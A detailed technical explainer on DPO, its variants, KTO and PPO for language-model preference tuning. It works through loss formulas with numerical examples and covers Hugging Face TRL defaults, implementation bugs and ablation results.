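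This is consistent with the derivation. If people had compared all possible responses, the margins between them would fix every probability, since the probabilities must sum to one. Preference datasets usually cover only two responses per prompt and do not constrain the others. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model. The constraint is only implicit because no term in the loss measures the divergence over the policy's own output.

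The gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability when considered alone, so a fall may seem surprising. But the two responses share the model's parameters, and lowering one can drag down the other. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of their log-probabilities. After a small step of plain gradient descent, the changes are proportional to

```
chosen response:    |g_w|² − g_w·g_l
rejected response:  g_w·g_l − |g_l|²
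```

If |g_w|² is 4, |g_l|² is 9 and g_w·g_l is 5, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by −1 and that of the rejected response by −4. Both responses become less probable, but the margin grows by 3. This can happen when the responses are similar, so that their gradients point in similar directions, and the rejected response has the larger gradient.

Hugging Face reports that, in practice, DPO typically widens the margin between chosen and rejected responses more by making rejected responses less probable than by making chosen ones more probable, but gives no measurements. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that when the learning rate is too high, the implied rewards of both good and bad responses fall, although ideally only those of bad responses should.

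TRL logs the quantities needed to notice this. For the shifted pair, `rewards/chosen` would be −0.8 and `rewards/rejected` −1.3, while `rewards/margins` would be 0.5 and `rewards/accuracies` would count the pair as correct. The last two metrics alone would make the run look healthy. Judged win rates can also miss damage. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that online DPO with a weak automatic judge produced win rates above 90 per cent alongside drops of more than 10 per cent in benchmark accuracy.

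### Remedies and their limits

After lowering the learning rate, the simplest remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, equal to the negative log-probability of the chosen response. In the running example, the DPO update multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability by β times the weight, or 0.038. An SFT term with a weight of 1, averaged over the response's 20 tokens, adds 1/20 = 0.05 to that coefficient. With the gradients from the calculation above, this changes the effect on the chosen response's log-probability from −0.038 to +0.162, so it rises instead of falling.

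If the SFT term is a sum over tokens instead, its coefficient is 1, about 26 times DPO's, and training becomes mostly imitation. A report of "DPO with an SFT term" is therefore incomplete without the term's weight and how it handles length. TRL lets users combine losses and choose their weights. Its documentation gives weights of 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for a binary-classifier loss and 1.0 for SFT to reproduce Mixed Preference Optimization, a method for multimodal reasoning.

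Other remedies change the preference loss so that it depends on each response's implied reward as well as the margin. Among the losses TRL lists, NCA optimises the absolute likelihood of each response, and SPPO sets reward targets of 1/2 for the chosen response and −1/2 for the rejected one. The example's rewards of 0.2 and −0.3 are much closer to SPPO's targets than the shifted pair's −0.8 and −1.3, but DPO's loss is the same for both pairs because each has a margin of 0.5. The training code from Cerebras, an AI chip maker, offers a variant called `dpop` (DPO-Positive), which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

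However, a fall in the chosen response's probability is not always harmful. Preference data often come from older or weaker models, and a policy that already writes better answers than the chosen ones gains little from imitating them. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) therefore has two versions. `apo_zero` raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, and Hugging Face recommends it when the policy's answers are worse than the chosen responses. `apo_down` lowers both probabilities, the rejected response's more strongly, and is for policies whose answers are already better. An SFT term would pull such a policy towards the weaker answers.

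Ethayarajh and colleagues write that if the reference model has already gone through SFT or an earlier round of alignment, the average reward of good responses may stay flat even under ideal settings, because the reference model is hard to improve on. A flat `rewards/chosen` curve is therefore not a sign of failure. A steep fall is a reason to read samples of the policy's output, because the logged rewards cover only responses in the dataset and don't show which other responses became more likely.

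### Default settings in three implementations

For the KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took most of their DPO settings from the original DPO paper. The table compares the settings in the two papers with TRL's defaults in August 2026, when v1.10.0 was the latest stable version.

| Setting | Rafailov and colleagues | Ethayarajh and colleagues | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
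| Learning rate | 1e-6 | 5e-7 | 1e-6 |
| Warm-up | 150 steps | – | none |
| Optimiser | RMSProp | RMSProp | AdamW |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 | 8 per device |
| Reference model | SFT model, or one fitted to chosen responses | usually an SFT model | the starting policy |
| Added SFT term | none | none | optional |

Sources disagree about DPO's original learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite the DPO paper for a default of 5e-7 for models with 8 billion parameters, but the paper's appendix gives 1e-6, and its largest models had 6 billion parameters. A configuration file from July 2023 that a user posted on Hugging Face, apparently from a run with the original code, also has 1e-6. People trying to reproduce the original setting may therefore use either value. Ethayarajh and colleagues found performance more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other hyperparameter, so this twofold difference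 could affect a close comparison.

The change of optimiser is probably less drastic than it looks, because RMSProp and AdamW both divide each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. AdamW also averages the gradient over recent steps and can apply weight decay, which TRL sets to zero by default. With either optimiser, this rescaling means that multiplying the whole loss by a constant barely changes the steps. In practice, β therefore affects training mainly through how soon the weight on each pair fades.

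Less prominent defaults also differ. The 2023 configuration trains for one pass over the data and limits the gradient's norm to 10, while TRL defaults to three passes and a limit of 1. The number of passes matters especially for DPO because its loss has no minimum at any finite margin, so each pass can widen the margins on the same pairs. The 2023 file also stores the policy in 32-bit precision and the reference model in 16-bit precision, so rounding can make the first loss differ slightly from 0.693 even though the two models start as copies.

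### The choice of reference model

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, one model generates both responses in every pair, people compare them, and the same model serves as the reference during training. Most developers reuse public datasets instead. If the SFT model that generated the data is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference. Otherwise, they fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the dataset.

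TRL does not run SFT before DPO automatically. Unless the user supplies a reference model, TRL uses the policy as it was before DPO training. Someone who loads an instruction-tuned model and a public dataset therefore gets a reference model that did not generate the responses and was not trained on them. A user can follow the original procedure by running SFT on the chosen responses first. The instructions in a copy of the original repository, GitHub's *direct preference optimization*, also place SFT before DPO and recommend preference data from the same distribution as the SFT data.

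Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO directly from the pretrained model, without SFT, rambled, invented entire conversations, and gave much longer responses. Both the starting policy and the reference model lacked SFT in those runs, so the result doesn't separate the effect of a poor reference model from that of a poor starting point.

The derivation shows that the reference model can strongly affect the result. Under the optimal policy, the odds between two responses equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). With a reward difference of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 148. If the rejected response is 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model, it is still nearly 7 times as probable under the optimal policy. The implied rewards order the pair correctly, so TRL's accuracy metric counts it as a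 success, but the policy would still generate the rejected response more often. When labels contradict each other, this dependence on the reference model can also make the answer that most people reject the more probable one.

Some implementations can drop the reference model. The original repository has a `reference_free` option, and the code for *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, which uithub mirrors, has a similar flag. If the option sets the reference gap to zero, the example's margin becomes 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 and its weight only 0.076. Even before training, the margin is 2.0 and the loss 0.127, mostly because the rejected response is twice as long.

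A developer can also update the reference model during training. TRL's `sync_ref_model` option, which is off by default, periodically replaces the reference model with a mixture of the current policy and the old reference. The policy's share of the mixture defaults to 0.6 in TRL, with an update every 512 steps, and to 0.9 in EasyDeL, with an update every 64. After 512 steps, TRL's reference model would retain 40 per cent of its original weights, while EasyDeL's, under the same mixing formula, would retain one part in a hundred million. Each update brings the log-ratios closer to zero, which increases the gradient from pairs that had nearly stopped affecting training. The policy can then drift much farther from its starting point than the value of β suggests.

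### Label smoothing and the menu of losses

Ordinary DPO treats every recorded preference as certain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, make this explicit by treating several preference losses as distances between the policy's margin and a target margin. DPO's target is infinite. Conservative DPO (cDPO) has a finite target because it assumes that some labels are wrong. With an assumed error rate ε and a margin m, its loss is

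```
L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)
```

If ε is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, and training reduces larger margins. This limits overconfidence, but the chosen response's probability can still fall because the loss depends only on the margin.

Robust DPO also assumes an error rate, but it corrects for wrong labels in the opposite way. It chooses a loss whose average over random label errors equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels:

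```
L_robust = [ −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)
```

For the example's margin of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.378 under ordinary DPO. Conservative DPO lowers it to 0.278, while robust DPO raises it to 0.503 to compensate for the effect of wrong labels. Robust DPO also has no finite target for the margin.

In TRL, the effect of `label_smoothing` depends on the version. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says that setting it between 0 and 0.5 switches the trainer to conservative DPO. In the current edition, the parameter applies only to robust DPO and EXO, another preference loss. An old script that sets `label_smoothing=0.1` and keeps the default loss would therefore have trained with conservative DPO under the older version, but should now train with ordinary DPO. According to SourcePulse's *direct-preference-optimization* summary,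 the original repository also implements conservative DPO and IPO, a squared-error alternative.

TRL's `DPOTrainer` now accepts 15 loss types, so "trained with DPOTrainer" on a model card doesn't identify the loss. The default, `sigmoid`, is the loss derived above. `hinge` uses max(0, 1 − margin), which is 0.5 in the example and stops training on a pair once the log-ratios are 10 nats apart. `aot` compares sorted values across a batch, so its result depends on how many examples each GPU processes at once. `sft` doesn't use preferences.

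The default name, `sigmoid`, does not fully identify the loss, because a user can keep it and still replace the KL divergence behind the derivation with another measure of distance, weight pairs by their probability under the policy, or reduce the influence of tokens beyond the shorter response's length. At its extreme, the last option would exclude the final 20 tokens of the example's rejected response. Cerebras, whose DPO code derives from TRL's, offers only `sigmoid`, `hinge`, `ipo` and `dpop`, and `dpop` is not in TRL's current list.

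## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO)

KTO measures every response against one shared reference point, so each example needs only a prompt, a response and a label of desirable or undesirable. DPO needs pairs because it compares a chosen response with a rejected response to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected KTO's labels to carry less information than preferences, but thought developers could compensate by collecting more of them.

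### The loss

For a single example, the loss is

```
r  = log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]
z0 = KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), in practice an estimate

desirable response:     loss = λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (r − z0) ) ]
undesirable response:   loss = λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z0 − r) ) ]
```

Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and z0 is 0.5. The chosen response in the running example has a log-ratio of +2, which is 1.5 above the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.15), about 0.463. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, which is 3.5 below the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.35), about 0.413. A KTO run with default weights should begin with a loss of 0.5 for every response, because the policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training. The corresponding starting loss for DPO is 0.693.

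The logistic function σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power curve and keeps its general shape, flattening for both large gains and large losses. β sets how quickly it flattens, so in prospect theory's terms, a higher β means more risk aversion for gains and more risk seeking for losses. With β = 0.5, the example's losses would be 0.321 and 0.148, and the rejected response would be close to the flat part of the curve. In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues added it to KTO's value function deliberately, though they note that it has a similar effect in practice.

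KTO replaces Kahneman and Tversky's loss-aversion multiplier λ with two weights, λ_D and λ_U. The original λ multiplies any outcome below the reference point, whereas λ_D multiplies the loss of every desirable response and λ_U the loss of every undesirable one, regardless of which side of the reference point z0 the response is on. The two schemes coincide only once training has moved all desirable responses above z0 and all undesirable ones below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a larger λ_D for desirable responses that are still below z0, but leave the design of such a scheme to later work.

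KTO fits the HALO definition with a normalising factor of 1, the policy itself as the reference-point distribution Q, and σ(βz) as the value function. The coefficient a is −λ_D for a desirable response and +λ_U for an undesirable one. The sign is positive for undesirable responses because 1 − σ(−u) equals σ(u), so the rejected response's loss of 0.413 can also be written as σ(−0.35).

With z = r − z0, the gradient for one example is

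```
desirable:     −λ_D · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · gradient of log π_θ(y|x)
undesirable:   +λ_U · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · gradient of log π_θ(y|x)
```

A training step raises the probability of a desirable response and lowers that of an undesirable one, by an amount that depends on σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)). This product corresponds to DPO's weight σ(r_l − r_w) but has a different shape. The table compares the two, and its first column is βz for a desirable response in KTO and the margin between the implied rewards in DPO.

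| Scaled gain or loss | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The gradients of both DPO and KTO shrink to almost zero on examples that the policy already gets right. On examples that it gets badly wrong, DPO's gradient stays near full strength, while KTO's is close to zero. Most of the argument about KTO's strengths and weaknesses is based on this difference.

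KTO also scores the two responses in a pair separately, so a fall in the chosen response's probability can raise its loss even when DPO's margin is unchanged. When both log-ratios in the example fall by 10, to −8 and −13, the DPO loss stays at 0.474. Under KTO with z0 still at 0.5, the chosen response's loss rises from 0.463 to 0.701, and its weight becomes larger than the rejected response's (0.210 against 0.163).

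No gradient flows through the reference point z0, so it affects training only by changing the weight on each example. The effect is tiny in the running example, where moving z0 from 0 to 0.5 changes the chosen response's weight from 0.2475 to 0.2486. It is larger when the policy has drifted a long way. For a desirable response with a log-ratio of 25, the weight is 0.070 if z0 is 0 and 0.235 if z0 is 20. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe z0 as a check on crude improvements, because if training raises the log-ratios of all responses together, z0 rises as well and the loss doesn't fall. For example, if the chosen response's log-ratio goes from 2 to 3 while z0 goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the loss remains 0.463. However, without a gradient through z0, no training step acts directly to keep it low.

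### Estimating the reference point

Computing the KL divergence properly would require slow sampling from the policy at every step. KTO uses responses that are already in the batch instead:

1. Take the m prompts and responses in a microbatch, which is the set of examples that one device processes in one pass.
2. Shift the responses by one place so that each prompt is next to somebody else's response: x1 with y2, x2 with y3, and so on, until xm with y1.
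3. Compute the log-ratio of each mismatched pair. This costs an additional forward pass.
4. Average the m log-ratios, and replace the average with zero if it is negative.
5. Use the result as z0 for every example in the microbatch, with no gradient through it.

Here is an invented microbatch of four, with the running example's chosen response in row 1 and its rejected response in row 3:

| Row | Log-ratio with its own response | Borrowed response | Log-ratio of the mismatched pair |
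|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | from row 2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | from row 3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −3.0 | from row 4 | +2.0 |
| 4 | −2.0 | from row 1 | −1.0 |

The last column averages 0.5, the value of z0 used above. The estimate does not use the second column. Matched responses are often in a dataset because somebody picked them as clearly good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be unusually large in either direction.

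The estimate is biased partly because it averages over dataset responses paired with prompts they don't answer, whereas the KL divergence averages over responses the policy would write to a given prompt. The estimated average can therefore be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Replacing negative values with zero then pushes the estimate up. If two microbatches average +1 and −1, for example, their mean becomes 0.5 instead of 0. The policy may also learn to give undesirable responses a low probability whatever the prompt, which lowers the mismatched log-ratios too and biases the estimate downward.

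Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by pointing out that people would also misjudge the reference point, since they don't know everything a model might write and would give too much weight to the responses they rated recently. This comparison makes a biased estimate easier to justify in a loss based on human psychology, but it isn't evidence that this particular bias helps training.

With a microbatch of one, the shift pairs the response with its own prompt, so z0 becomes the example's own log-ratio. The chosen response, at +2, would have a reference point of +2 and a loss of 0.5. Because no gradient flows through z0, training would keep raising the response's probability with the maximum weight of 0.25, however probable it had already become. The rejected response, at −3, would have a reference point of 0 because of the floor. Desirable responses would therefore never reach the flat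 part of the curve for gains, though undesirable ones still could.

If the developer has already run SFT on the desirable responses and uses the SFT model as the reference, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the developer can then set z0 = 0 and skip the extra pass. They consider the estimate necessary when there was no SFT or when the SFT data are not part of the KTO data. In Hugging Face's TRL code from August 2025, the loss type `apo_zero_unpaired` computes KTO with z0 fixed at zero, but Hugging Face recommends it for a different situation, when the user believes the desirable responses are better than the model's usual output.

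### The reference point in the paper, HALOs and TRL

The paper estimates z0 separately for each microbatch. Hugging Face's TRL library averages the mismatched log-ratios on each device, then averages across devices, and only then applies the floor at zero. Suppose the first device holds a chosen response and has an average log-ratio of +1.5, while the second holds a rejected response and has an average of −0.5. Under the paper's formula, z0 is 1.5 on the first device and 0 on the second, and the losses are 0.488 and 0.426. In TRL, z0 is 0.5 on both devices, and the losses are 0.463 and 0.413. TRL's estimate uses more examples, and averaging before applying the floor reduces the upward bias.

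Neither method pools examples across the successive passes of gradient accumulation, which sums their gradients before one optimiser step. A developer can reach an effective batch size of 32 with eight devices processing four examples each, or with one device processing four examples eight times. In TRL, z0 comes from 32 mismatched pairs in the first case and only four in the second, so the second run has a much noisier reference point.

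Advice on batch sizes only partly reflects this. Ethayarajh and colleagues require a microbatch of at least two, recommend an effective batch size between 8 and 128, and use 32 in their experiments. Hugging Face's trainer raises an error if the per-device batch size is one. In its current documentation, Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step and an effective batch size of 16 to 128, and warns that a large effective batch cannot correct a poor KL estimate from a small per-step batch.

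Data order matters more in TRL than one would expect from the formula. Before training begins, the trainer creates the mismatched pairs in blocks of the per-device batch size. It then reads the dataset in order to keep each block together, so each prompt has the same mismatched response in every epoch. If a file lists the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt on adjacent lines, the shift often fails to produce a mismatch. In blocks of two, it only swaps the two responses. For the running example, this gives an average of (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, which the floor raises to zero. In larger blocks with an even number of rows, half of the shifted responses still belong to the prompt they are paired with. Shuffling the dataset before passing it to the trainer makes such cases rare.

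HALOs implements KTO in `KTOTrainer` and also gives simplified versions in its two READMEs. According to Contextual AI, the simplified version in the older README relies on each batch containing both desirable and undesirable responses, while `KTOTrainer` does not. The table compares KTO itself with the older README's version and with the "dummy" version in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, for a batch containing only the running example's pair.

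| Version | z0 for chosen | z0 for rejected | Chosen loss | Rejected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO with z0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.463 | 0.413 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 (`apo_zero_unpaired`) | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.426 |
| KTO with a microbatch of one | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.426 |
| Dummy version, current README | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.426 |
| Simplified version, older README | 0 | 2 | 0.450 | 0.378 |

The third and fourth rows have the same losses but train differently. The chosen response contributes nothing to training in the dummy version, but it contributes at the maximum weight with a microbatch of one. Matching losses therefore do not prove that two implementations agree.

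Neither README includes the real trainer's code, so anyone comparing it with TRL has to check `trainers.py` to see whether the trainer pools the estimate across devices and where it applies the floor.

### Fixes to KTO in TRL

TRL's KTO trainer has changed several times, and some of the changes came from KTO's inventor, Ethayarajh (`kawine` on GitHub). According to Hugging Face's notes for release 0.8.2, *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*, Ethayarajh and a contributor called claralp fixed "interleaving, reporting, and hanging bugs". In the same release, claralp also corrected the logging of metrics, and a third change sped up data processing.

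The notes give only titles, but the later code indicates what may have gone wrong. According to a comment in Hugging Face's 2025 version, gathering results from several devices will hang if one of them has an empty list, which can happen when its microbatch contains only desirable or only undesirable responses. The trainer now creates an empty tensor for the missing class. It also logs sums and counts for each class and divides the sums by the counts at the end, because averaging the batch averages would give the wrong result when the number of desirable responses varies between batches.

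Release 0.12.0 included another change by Ethayarajh, which Hugging Face lists as "minor KTO setting changes + KL batch size". The documentation for the previous version, v0.11.4, recommends an effective batch size of 8 to 32 and gives no minimum per step. Hugging Face also advised users with small datasets at that time to try smaller batches. Later documentation recommends at least four examples per step. A comment in the 2025 code still describes blocks of "total_batch_size", although the code beneath it uses the batch size of one device. This suggests that earlier versions borrowed responses from across the total batch and that the 0.12.0 change matched the borrowed responses to the examples each device processes. If so, the same script would compute different values of z0 before and after the update.

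The other KTO fixes in 0.12.0 affect particular kinds of run:

- One contributor fixed the handling of empty prompts.
- Another corrected the logged logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities.
- The trainer stopped trying to add a beginning-of-text token for models that have none.
- A bug had set the coefficient of the auxiliary loss to zero in four trainers, including KTO's. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, use this loss to spread the work evenly.

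The last bug is the most serious for anyone comparing results, because before version 0.12.0 a user could turn on the auxiliary loss for a mixture-of-experts model and still train without it.

When KTO returned to TRL's main package after v1.0, the reorganised trainer kept the constraints on batch size and data order. According to Hugging Face, users can now set the sampling strategy, but it must be `sequential` for any loss type that estimates the KL term. In the 2025 code, the trainer enforced this order automatically.

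### What the ablations show

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by removing or changing them one at a time. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. The table gives scores on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks), TydiQA (questions in several languages) and AlpacaEval 2 (scored by win rate).

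| Model | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| KTO without a reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

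The concave version replaces 1 − σ with −log σ, the function in DPO. Its weight on a badly wrong example approaches 1 instead of falling to zero, so the change isolates the main difference between KTO and DPO. It lowered scores by 11 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, which is the best evidence in the paper that KTO benefits from giving such examples almost no weight.

The linear version has no flat part, so training keeps pushing down the likelihood of every undesirable response at constant strength. Unlikelihood training in the DPO paper had the same property and produced repetitive text. The linear version mostly hurt performance on BBH, where the score fell to 6.1, while the AlpacaEval win rate stayed above 10.

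The evidence for z0 is weaker. Removing it lowered the GSM8K score by 4 points and the BBH score by 3.6, and hardly changed the win rate. Every GSM8K score in the paper's ablations is a multiple of 0.5, as would happen with a 200-question test. If the test had 200 questions, the 4-point drop is a difference of eight questions, which could easily be due to chance. The 11-point drop for the concave version would be a difference of 22 questions. The paper gives no error margins for these scores.

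Changing KTO's design makes it worse on most of the benchmarks in the table, but TydiQA is an exception. On TydiQA, standard KTO scored 5 points below the SFT model, and four of the five modified versions beat standard KTO.

The version without a reference model treats π_ref as assigning every response the same probability. The difference r − z0 then reduces to the response's log-probability plus the entropy of the policy. (The paper prints a minus sign before the entropy, but the subtraction gives a plus.) This version uses less memory and scored within 1 point of standard KTO on BBH. It was more sensitive to λ_D, and changing that weight from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

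The people who designed the loss produced all of these results, mostly on a single base model and dataset. The current version of the paper adds recommended settings for newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but does not repeat the ablations on them.

### Unbalanced data

Businesses that collect binary feedback rarely get equal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues simulated this by randomly discarding desirable responses before training Llama-7B. Discarding 90 per cent left one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, most of which no longer had a preferred counterpart. The KTO model trained on this data still did better than a DPO model trained on the complete pairs.

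This experiment also addresses the suspicion that KTO had worked elsewhere only because its examples came from preference pairs. If that were so, breaking up most of the pairs should have hurt it. In a related test with Mistral-7B and the OpenAssistant dataset, the researchers kept only one response for each prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the training data. KTO again did better than DPO.

The discarding experiment relied on the weights to compensate for the missing responses. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, the paper recommends

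```
1  ≤  (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U)  ≤  3/2
```

With one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15 satisfy the rule. The experiment used λ_D = 13.33, for a weighted ratio of 4:3. Hugging Face's documentation gives a narrower range, from 1:1 to 4:3, and the trainer warns users whose weights fall outside it. According to the warning, users should either raise one weight or lower the other, but not both. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable responses, setting λ_D to 10 and λ_U to 0.1 would correct for the imbalance twice, giving a weighted ratio of 10:1.

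The recommended interval is a rule of thumb from a few datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three human feedback datasets, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. In the Zephyr ablations with balanced data, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4, even though the ratio stayed within the interval. Lowering λ_D to 0.5 reduced the score to 30.5. The interval favours desirable responses because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, the researchers suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better.

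A KTO dataset may have only one kind of label, desirable or undesirable, although Hugging Face required at least one example of each in v0.11.4. In its current documentation, Hugging Face reports that some users have succeeded with only one kind and recommends a cautious learning rate when all responses are undesirable, but it gives no measurements. The KTO paper tested training on only desirable responses, using the same ones that SFT would use. With β = 0.01, the average score over six benchmarks was 29.6, almost the same as SFT's 29.7. With β = 0.1, the average was 31.1, and the GSM8K score rose from 1.0 to 12.5.

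### Learning rate and β

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, and they recommend starting at 5e-6 with AdamW. They attribute the difference to KTO's smaller rewards after subtracting the reference point. KTO's weight is also half of DPO's at the start of training, 0.25 against 0.5. Neither fact fully explains the range, because AdamW and RMSProp largely cancel a constant difference in gradient size. It is safer to treat the recommendation as a finding from their experiments.

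The paper's main comparisons used a different setup from the one advised here. Unless otherwise noted, they used DPO's default learning rate and RMSProp for every method to keep the conditions equal, so KTO's learning rate may have been lower than optimal.

TRL's documentation conflicts with the paper on the learning rate. Hugging Face advises that the rate should typically not exceed 1e-6 when β = 0.1, and should be lower still for smaller β. The paper's recommended settings all use 5e-6, including two with β = 0.05. The default in TRL v0.11.4 was 5e-7, a tenth of the paper's recommendation. Hugging Face strongly recommends staying between 5e-7 and 5e-6, while the paper presents 5e-6 as a starting point and suggests that larger models may benefit from a higher rate. A developer would do better to test several rates than to rely on either default.

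The choice of β depends on the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 in most cases, 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and up to 0.5 if the reference model is already very good. Their settings for Llama-3 8B are 0.05 after SFT, 0.1 for KTO alone and 0.25 for the instruction-tuned version. For Zephyr, the best value also depended on the task. As β increased from 0.01 to 0.5, GSM8K fell from 54.0 to 45.0, while BBH rose from 49.8 to 51.8.

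### Contradictory preferences and underfitting

KTO's designers did not expect it to match DPO on preference data, and they offer a theorem about contradictory labels as part of the explanation for its success. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a and b, and a proportion p of people, more than half, prefer a. DPO's loss for this prompt is lowest when the margin between the implied rewards equals log[p/(1 − p)], which gives

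```
π(a)/π(b) = ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β) · π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)
```

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, about 58. If the reference model assigns b 148 times the probability of a, DPO's optimal policy still assigns b about 2.6 times the probability of a, even though most people prefer a. With p = 0.51, the factor is only about 1.5, so a slight bias toward b in the reference model is enough to make the optimal policy favor b.

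Under KTO, each comparison becomes two binary examples, so a is desirable in a proportion p of its examples and undesirable in the rest. For equal weights of 1, the average loss from the two responses adds up to

```
1 − (2p − 1) · [ σ( β(r_a − z0) ) − σ( β(r_b − z0) ) ]
```

With p = 0.6, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.2, so the contradictory labels partly cancel and the net effect always favours a. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with z0 held fixed, each KTO update raises the probability of a relative to b, regardless of which output is more probable under the reference model.

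The theorem exaggerates the contrast between DPO and KTO because it compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's updates also favour a at first, but they stop when the margin reaches log 1.5 (about 0.405), a gap of 4 nats between the log-ratios. KTO has no such stopping point, so it can overturn the reference model's preference. But its updates shrink as the rewards move away from z0, and the theorem does not establish that a real run would last long enough for this to happen.

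The result also requires equal weights. With p = 0.6, λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 2, KTO lowers the value of both responses, though it lowers b's more. Favouring the majority is also not always desirable. The paper acknowledges that many theories of fairness would reject it, and that labellers may not represent the model's users. With a 51 to 49 split, KTO keeps pushing towards the slightly more popular answer, while DPO would settle close to the reference model's odds.

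KTO can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. Suppose somebody marks a terrible answer as desirable, and its log-ratio is −50. With β = 0.1 and z0 = 0, its KTO weight is 0.007, so the mistake hardly affects training. DPO would give nearly full weight to a mislabeled pair with a margin of −50.

The same mechanism creates a risk of underfitting. An example may have a very low log-ratio because it is difficult rather than mislabelled, and KTO downweights it in either case. A correct answer in a style that the policy has learned to avoid would get the same weight of 0.007. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. With β = 0.01, the weight of that answer rises to 0.235, close to the maximum, but the weight of the mislabelled example rises equally.

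The KTO paper concludes that DPO should work better when preference data has little noise and few contradictions, and that KTO should work better when the data has more of both. The ablation with the concave value function supports the mechanism indirectly. The paper does not report a direct test, which would add known amounts of label noise to one dataset and find the level at which KTO begins to outperform DPO.

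## PPO, online and offline

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) normally trains on responses that the policy has just generated, whereas DPO and KTO learn from a fixed dataset. In the HALOs library, however, "PPO" refers to a version that trains on a fixed dataset without a reward model. The two versions use the same clipped loss but differ in nearly everything else.

### One round of online PPO

Online PPO repeats the following steps until training ends:

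1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The trainer stores the probability of every token, and the policy at this moment becomes the "old policy", π_old.
2. A reward model gives each complete response a single score.
3. The frozen reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the trainer converts the difference into a penalty on each token.
4. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
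5. The trainer compares these predictions with the rewards that followed. The result is an advantage for each token, which is positive if things went better than predicted.
6. The policy takes several gradient steps on the batch. The trainer then discards the batch and returns to step 1.

The old policy changes every round and limits how far the policy can move in that round, while the frozen reference model limits how far it can move in total.

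Each token's reward is

```
reward_t = −β · log[ π_old(y_t|…) / π_ref(y_t|…) ],   plus the reward model's score at the last token
```

Suppose the policy has just generated the running example's chosen response, the reward model scores it 1, and β is 0.05. The log-ratio is +2, so the penalty is 0.1 in total, or 0.005 for each of the 20 tokens, which leaves a reward of 0.9. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so its penalty is negative and adds 0.15 to its score.

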